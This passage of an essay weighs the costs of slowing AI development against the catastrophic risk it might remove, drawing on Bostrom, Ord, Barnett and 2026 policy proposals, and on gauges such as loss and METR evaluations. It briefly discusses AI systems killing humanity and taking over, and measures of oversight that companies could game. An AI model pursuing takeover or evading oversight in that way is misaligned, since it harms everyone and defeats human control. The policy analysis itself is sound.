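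Jones assumes that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. This fits a simple person-affecting view, since each person's risk is the same in both cases. Bostrom (2026) accordingly allows the extinction risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On an impersonal view, the certain death of 10% is far less bad, because the survivors can have descendants.

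### What delay costs the future

Bostrom (2003) took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste*. He began with two estimates of what humanity loses if it settles the surrounding galaxies later than it could. One assumes ordinary human bodies, and the other assumes that computers powered by stars could simulate human minds.

| Step | Ordinary people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in our supercluster of galaxies | 10^13 | 10^13 |
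| People each star could support | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| People alive at once | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost for each second of delay | Over 10^13 | About 10^29 |

Even the lower estimate is more than ten trillion lives a second, which looks like an argument for going as fast as possible.

Bostrom nonetheless concludes that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety first even if that means a very long delay. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future is a billion years long and equally good throughout, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or 10 million years. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from settling space late, but writers now often use it for the loss from never settling it, according to the Effective Altruism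 Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

On the person-affecting view, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies much less delay. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, a one-point reduction added 14 years of expected life and a year's delay removed about 28, so people should wait only about six months for each point. The views differ because of the people who die during the delay. Each of them loses the chance of a 1,400-year life, and the person-affecting view counts that loss. On the impersonal view, other people can live in those later centuries, so the world loses only about one year's worth of good lives.

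The argument for long delays holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. If humanity had only 10,000 more years on Earth, all equally good, reducing risk by a percentage point would still be worth 100 years' delay. Counting just one future generation nearly doubled the spending Jones recommends in his baseline case. But the argument depends on counting people far in the future about as much as people today. Bostrom thinks it holds under some discounting of future well-being. If well-being counted for 1% less each year, though, a steady future would be worth only 100 years of its annual value, and reducing risk by a percentage point would be worth only one year's delay.

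In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, a loss he compares to disasters such as poverty and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of living that long below 1%. If the rewards are enormous, even that chance matters, and people have to stay alive to receive them. He therefore concluded that someone with this view should care about speed as well as safety, and he worked out the delays 23 years later.

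### Moving everything forward by a year

The philosopher Toby Ord questions how much humanity gains from faster progress. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he measures the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, he considers how that area would change if all progress came a year earlier, which depends on whether humanity's end would also come earlier.

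Suppose quality of life rises by one point each period and humanity has five periods left.

| Case | Quality of life in each period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Progress as usual | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| One period ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| One period ahead, end comes one period sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, for example by an asteroid, faster progress replaces a period at today's quality with an extra one at the highest quality. If people cause the end themselves, through a weapon they invent or resources they use up, faster progress brings the end closer, and they lose the period at today's quality without gaining another. Ord doesn't say which is more likely. Even if the date is fixed, the gain is at most one period's worth of value, which is small if the future is long.

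Ord thinks economists have missed this because their models usually assume progress goes on forever. Clancy's model stops after 300 years, but it does so regardless of how fast progress is, so its end is fixed in Ord's sense.

A human-pace limit would slow AI-driven changes, while elections, treaty talks and moral arguments could go on at their usual speed. Ord suggests that speeding up moral and institutional progress could be good even if speeding up everything is bad, and that delaying technology might help too. The limit would have a similar effect, unless AI would have improved institutions as much as it improved weapons.

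### The case against counting the far future

Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder who doubts that delay removes much risk, also rejects the argument that the interests of future generations justify slowing AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he points out that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years. He adds that nobody would start a war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years, so he sees no reason to accept such calculations for AI.

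Barnett also argues that an asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxies. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but civilisation would continue, so in his view the deaths have to be weighed against the lives that AI could save. He would accept a year's delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one.

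That second judgement depends on how much AI would do for medicine. One percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths. A decade's delay would lead to about 600 million deaths if AI could end all deaths at once, and 60 million if it could prevent a tenth of them. If we count only deaths among people alive today, a decade is too long to wait for a one-point reduction in risk only if AI would prevent more than about one death in seven.

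If forecasts for the year 3000 are worthless, the calculation can't count the centuries of extra life that people might gain from AI either. A commenter on Barnett's post complained that Barnett was unsure about the harms of AI but took its benefits for granted. The effects of extinction 500 years from now are also easier to forecast than those of most things, such as a housing policy, because extinction is permanent.

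One difficulty with the replacement argument is that AI could help someone make a virus that killed everyone before machines could run without people. The power stations would then fail, and no AI would survive either. David Denkenberger objected in the comments under Barnett's post that a future run by AI would have to be almost exactly as valuable as one run by people for the choice not to matter in the long run. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, in which case the gain is a brief extra period of human control. Denkenberger replied that this requires near certainty that people would eventually lose control. If there were a one in a billion chance that people would keep control permanently, and 10^23 lives were at stake, the expected number of lives would be 10^14, more than 10,000 times the present population.

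Barnett objects most to the size of that number. He writes elsewhere that the argument "fails on its own terms", independently of his views about risk, because it makes everyone alive count for almost nothing. But one can reject such numbers and still give the future some weight. Many people want their grandchildren to have grandchildren, and would regard a painless end to all births as a disaster even if it shortened nobody's life. Bostrom acknowledges that living people may have such preferences, though his models leave them out. A person-affecting view that counted what people want, as well as how long they live, would favour longer delays than those in his tables.

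### Young and old, rich and poor

People alive today also have different interests in speed. Bostrom's tables assume an average person with 40 years left to live. The table below applies his timing formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming a 20% risk and safety progress of 20% a year.

| Years left to live | Best delay | Risk of killing everyone at which launching is best |
|---|---|---|
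| 60 | 4.9 years | 7% |
| 40 | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 20 | 6 months | 18% |
| 10 | None | 31% |
| 2 | None | 69% |

The formula implies that someone with two years to live would want to launch the AI even if the chance of it killing everyone were 69%, because they can't wait for better odds. The formula also assumes that a person's risk of death is the same every year. This understates how long the young can wait, because a healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade.

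These figures depend on a cure arriving as soon as the superintelligence does. If new treatments took eight years to get through trials, most patients with two years left would die under any policy. A human-pace limit that slowed only the design of medicines would mainly harm people who fall ill about a decade from now, many of whom are healthy today.

Old people may not want what the formula recommends for them. Haggstrom, who is 58, opposes rushing and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom notes that an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but that younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

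In Bostrom's analysis, poor people have a stronger interest in speed than rich people, because the life they put at risk is harder and the one they might gain is much better. They also tend to have fewer years left. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average years remaining but does not close it. However, the poor gain from speed only if the benefits reach them, and existing medicines often don't. Bostrom leaves aside which countries would benefit most.

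Dollar estimates tend to understate the interests of the poor. Because the value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, someone with a tenth of the income would normally count for much less. Governments avoid this within a country by using one figure for everyone, but applying an American figure only to American lives leaves out most of the people a delayed medicine could save.

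### Extra weight for the worst off

Prioritarian ethical theories give more weight to a benefit if it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose that waiting another year adds one year of expected life for each of 90 secure people and takes eight years from each of 10 sick people. Without weights, the group gains 90 years and loses 80, so waiting is better. If each year lost by a sick person counts one and a half times, the weighted loss is 120 years and waiting is worse.

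Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are badly off usually favours an earlier launch, but that depends on who counts as badly off. The old get extra weight if it means people with few years left, and the young do if it means people who have lived the fewest years so far. He rejects the second standard with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim, since both face the same total lifespan.

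He also considers the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This greatly favours delay, because the old have already had their full share and the young could lose theirs in a failed launch. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years left before seventy, and a successful launch would raise that to 39.4. If only those years count, the launch is worth at most a 6% risk of failure, compared with 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. A better quality of life after the launch would raise the limit.

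Bostrom rejects the full cup view, and again blames the illness and loneliness of old age for its appeal. In the study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, those still alive after a year were even less willing to give up time for better health than they had been at first. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf had underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. This counts against the idea that life after seventy has little value to the person living it. But someone could value every year of an old person's life and still think that reaching seventy matters more than reaching 700, so the finding doesn't settle whether a society should take risks with children's lives to provide more years after seventy.

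### Who agreed to the risk

In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the patient who might die also decides whether to have the operation. But a launch of superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who have never used AI and those who voted against the launch. Patients who die waiting for a cure did not choose the delay either. A vote can settle which policy a country follows, but children and people in other countries have no say in it. If a policy needed everyone's consent, governments could neither allow a launch nor delay one.

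Consent is more useful when the risk falls mainly on the person who accepts it. A dying patient who agreed to take an AI-designed drug that had fewer checks would bear most of the harm if it failed. A company can't accept the risk of a catastrophe on behalf of everyone else. A human-pace limit could therefore let patients waive some checks on their own treatment without letting developers waive the checks on agents that can reach other people's computers.

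Barnett starts from a presumption of liberty and argues that caution is not neutral, because a government must impose it by coercion. That is a good reason to keep a limit narrow, but a weaker objection to limiting work that endangers others, since governments already restrict what people may do with explosives and dangerous germs.

The disagreement is partly about whether blocking a cure harms patients or only fails to help them. Barnett argues that a government that forcibly delays a cure harms patients, just as a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient harms that patient. An opponent replied that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure harms nobody, and that patients have no right to the results of other people's work. Patients could sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, the opponent said, but not an agency that turned down a research grant. Barnett answered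 that declining to help is different from using force to stop someone else from helping.

Whether a loss is called a harm or a missed benefit matters because many people think harming someone requires a stronger reason than leaving them without a benefit. Barnett gives little weight to the difference between causing harm and allowing it. If that difference does matter, it also counts against developers, because launching a dangerous system is an act, while a government that permits the launch is only failing to prevent harm.

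The surgeon in Barnett's example endangers nobody else. Suppose instead that the operation might spread a deadly infection through the hospital. Making the surgeon wait until staff have checked the ventilation could still kill the patient, but it might be justified. A limit on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe resembles this case. A limit on designing an ordinary cancer drug is closer to the gunman, because trials would catch most bad drugs anyway, so the delay protects almost nobody.

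## Setting the costs against the risk reduction

The break-even risk reduction is the fall in catastrophic risk at which a limit's benefit equals its cost. Suppose a human-pace limit lowers American growth by one percentage point for one year and slows medical progress in proportion. Clancy valued a change a tenth of that size, so multiplying his unrounded figures by ten gives the value of this one.

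| Step | Per American | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost over 25 years | $22,500 | $7.65 trillion |
| Life lost: 18 days, at $282,000 a year | $14,100 | $4.79 trillion |
| Total cost | $36,600 | $12.4 trillion |
| Value of one point less extinction risk, at $10 million a life | $100,000 | $34 trillion |

The limit's benefits equal its costs if it lowers extinction risk by 12.4/34, or about 0.37, percentage points. Dividing the cost per person by the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives the same answer, because population cancels out.

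The cost is about 41% of a year's output, equal to five years at the 8.1% a year that Jones's simulations favoured on average. A risk reduction of 0.37 points is small enough for the VSL to apply without much distortion. The estimate of the health loss may be too high, though. The drug-lag figures implied that a 0.8-year delay would cause 50,000 to 100,000 American deaths a year, even with AI making medical progress ten times as fast. At $10 million each, those deaths would cost at most $1 trillion, which would lower the break-even risk reduction to about 0.25 points.

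People who dislike putting a price on life can compare years of life instead. On that measure, a fall in risk of about 0.13 points makes up for the lost health. This is half the figure worked out earlier for a full year of medical progress, and it does not include the lost income.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. Where the value of a life changes, the value of a life-year changes in proportion.

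| Assumption | Cost | Value of one point | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $12.4 trillion | $34 trillion | 0.37 points |
| Growth is 0.1 points lower | $1.2 trillion | $34 trillion | 0.04 points |
| Growth is 5 points lower | $62 trillion | $34 trillion | 1.8 points |
| Income catches up after five years | $6.3 trillion | $34 trillion | 0.19 points |
| VSL of $5 million | $10.0 trillion | $17 trillion | 0.59 points |
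| VSL of $14.2 million | $14.5 trillion | $48 trillion | 0.30 points |
| Lost defensive work adds 0.2 points of risk | $12.4 trillion | $34 trillion | 0.57 points |
| One future generation counts too | $24.9 trillion | $102 trillion | 0.24 points |

The VSL matters less than one might expect because it raises the value of both survival and the lost health. Future people would lose their lives in a catastrophe, but they would also inherit a slightly poorer economy, so the last row doubles both the income and the health loss. On a fully impersonal view, with thousands of future generations, the break-even would be close to zero.

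The growth forecast matters far more. In the 5-point row, AI would have raised growth to 10% and the limit holds it to 5%. With a loss that large, people would give up less for each point of risk reduction, so the true break-even is probably higher than 1.8. But using that figure requires believing that AI is about to transform the economy. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz remarks that opponents of the July letter want AI to go fast, but that the speed they have in mind is "not all that fast". Someone who expects AI to add half a point to growth can't claim that slowing it would lose five points.

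The risk that the limit removes is just as uncertain. If the starting risk is 10% and each year of safety work removes a fifth of what remains, a year's delay removes 2 points, more than five times the break-even. At a starting risk of 1%, it removes only 0.2 points, which is below the break-even. The limit breaks even at a starting risk of about 1.8%. This assumes that giving up one point of growth delays dangerous AI by a full year. If the delay were only the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day waiting period, the limit would break even at a starting risk of 5%.

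Each additional year of slowing removes less risk than the year before but costs about as much. With a 10% starting risk, the eighth year removes 0.42 percentage points and the ninth 0.34, so the slowdown should last eight years at most. With a 5% starting risk, it should end after five. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowing. On these figures, the last few of those years are worth their cost only if safety work is slow and steady or the starting risk is high.

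A limit that covers only half the danger needs twice as much time, or twice the starting risk, to break even. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American limit could also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

The calculation counts only Americans, who are about one in 24 of the people extinction would kill. It omits what other countries would lose if American medicines came late, smaller accidents such as outages from hurried software fixes, and disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Lost growth would fall hardest on people who depend on future cures or rising wages, which the average of $36,600 does not show. Finally, a government could roughly forecast the growth it would give up, but nobody has measured the reduction in risk it would get in return.

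### Limits that people can lift

A government does not have to fix the length of a limit in advance. Suppose the starting risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, and a year of research will show which. The government could keep the limit for three years whatever the research shows, or lift it after one year if the risk turns out to be 1%. Each year of the limit costs $12.4 trillion, and safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk a year.

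| | Fixed for three years | Lifted after a year if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $37.3 trillion | $24.9 trillion |
| Expected fall in risk | 2.68 points | 2.54 points |
| Value of the fall | $91 trillion | $86 trillion |
| Net benefit | $54 trillion | $61 trillion |

The adjustable limit reduces risk almost as much as the fixed limit, because there was little danger to remove in the two years it drops. It is worth about $7.5 trillion more, which is the value of the information.

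The advantage depends on accurate tests. If tests wrongly clear a 10% system one time in ten, the advantage falls to about $4 trillion. If they do so more than about one time in five, the fixed limit is better. Companies also have a strong interest in a favourable result, so the decision to lift a limit should not rest on tests they run themselves.

A complete halt may also produce less information than a slowdown. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a "critical window", the range of capabilities just short of the dangerous ones, where researchers can learn most about the danger. Nobody knows in advance where the window begins, and a pause that comes too early delays finding out. If the pause ends before AI reaches the window, it adds no research time there, and the chips and methods that build up during the pause may even move AI through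 the window faster.

He would therefore start slowing before the window and continue until safety work is no longer worthwhile, under a cap that rises at a rate governments can change. But the longer a cap lasts, the cheaper it becomes to exceed, so more companies and countries can cheat, and each has more to gain from it.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise prefers an adjustable speed to a pause, which he thinks would leave the world to resume from a worse position. But he says that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. He expects governments to attempt it soon anyway, and to use whatever version is available if nobody has worked out the details beforehand.

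### Narrower limits

A limit on the whole economy is an expensive way to slow one kind of work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* considers narrower options, including a ban on new data centres, which would also hold back specialised scientific tools, and a flat tax on AI use, which would fall as heavily on harmless uses as on dangerous ones. felipecalerof prefers to restrict the computing power companies spend on AI research, with a tax that rises with use and a hard cap above it. A tax works better where harm grows gradually, since companies can pay it to continue the most valuable uses, while a cap suits a danger that appears suddenly past some level.

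Writing for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan make a similar proposal. They want thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research that would apply only if pacing became necessary. Companies would then have incentives to move people and chips out of that work. Some of these resources would go into spreading AI through the economy, including applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The rest would go into research that makes further automation safer, such as ways to control AI agents, and into defences such as repairs to open-source software.

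Fist and Khan argue that such a limit need not slow innovation overall, because the same resources would support inventions in other fields. They also expect thresholds to make compromise easier. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research to a dangerous degree loses little by agreeing to a threshold they expect no company to reach. For now, Fist and Khan want only preparation, such as more openness about automated research and better technology for verifying agreements. A reader objected that one of their goals, extending the American lead, seems to require more of the research that they might later want to restrict. The proposal also leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, for later analysis.

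Suppose a limit of this kind lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points and costs $1.2 trillion, while a general human-pace limit costs $12.4 trillion. If each delays dangerous AI by a year, each lowers a 10% risk by 2 points. The general limit is then the better choice only if it lowers the risk by at least another 0.33 points, enough to justify the extra $11.2 trillion. It might do so by catching agents that attack other people's computers, but a rule covering only agents with access to those computers would catch them too.

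Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, put numbers on a narrower limit. AI companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would verify the figures, and a cap would hold down the share that goes into making models more capable. Their example shows what a company might change:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
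| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that screens for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get 2.7 times as much computing power as before, so the economy might grow faster for a while. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the delay to negotiate something more durable.

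More reviewers would also make a general limit cheaper, as they did at the FDA. If spending $300 billion on reviewers halved the growth loss, the cost would fall to $6.5 trillion and the risk reduction needed to break even would fall to 0.19 percentage points.

### Choosing what to measure

Every limit with a threshold needs a gauge. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his gauge is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, then

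loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI has measured loss on its own unpublished code since GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics by the time the loss reached about 0.76. That drop in loss means the models' typical probability for the right fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

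On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a policy based on this gauge in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

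Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Companies can also game it, since changes to the training or to the test move the score. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. His examples, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how far loss and ability can diverge:

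| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index of capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored well below o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of the progress in between. He still thinks the measure is useful and would like every company to publish its scores.

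The break-even calculation shows how much is lost by capping a poor measure of AI progress. Suppose a cap on loss is meant to delay dangerous AI by a year, but companies make up nine-tenths of the lost progress through reinforcement learning. The delay shrinks to about five weeks, and the cap lowers a 10% risk by only 0.22 points instead of 2, a reduction worth $7.5 trillion. If the cap still cost $12.4 trillion, it would do more harm than good. Even if the workaround recovered half of the lost growth, the cap would barely pay for itself, and only if the extra reinforcement learning added no danger of its own.

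Kaplan would combine several measures and let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but such evaluators have already met some difficulties. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and that much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

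Other measures may suit a human-pace limit better. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Auditors can check computing power against chips and electricity, so that measure is probably the hardest to fake. Oversight is closest to the purpose of a human-pace limit, but a company could report that people approved every action when they had only clicked "yes" without reviewing it.

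### Whether slower AI would spread faster

The calculation assumes that slowing AI lowers growth. Venkatesh Rao, a writer and consultant, disputes this from the side of people who want AI to advance quickly, arguing in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One plausible mechanism is that many companies may wait for models to settle before adopting them, because a company that spends six months rebuilding its work around one model wastes much of the effort if a very different one replaces that model after four. If slower models lowered growth by 0.5 points but faster adoption restored 0.3, the net loss would be $2.5 trillion and the break-even only 0.07 points.

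Nobody has measured that effect, and it applies mainly to frontier pacing. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would even have more computing power for adopting existing models. A human-pace limit would speed up adoption only if distrust of unchecked AI had been holding customers back.

AI companies have their own reasons to like a slower pace. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026), who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, accepts that their calls for pacing may be sincere, but adds that the companies would also gain time to reduce the overhangs that rapid improvement in models creates.

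A week after Rao's essay appeared, Ravi Kumar S took the other side in Time magazine with *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). Kumar is chief executive of Cognizant, a company with 350,000 staff that earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. On Cognizant's website, he argues that what matters now is "conversion speed", meaning how quickly businesses turn AI capacity into results. If so, slower improvement in the models would cost the economy less than he fears, because businesses have not yet made full use of the ones they have. His argument is a stronger objection to a human-pace limit, which would slow conversion itself wherever people could not check the work fast enough.
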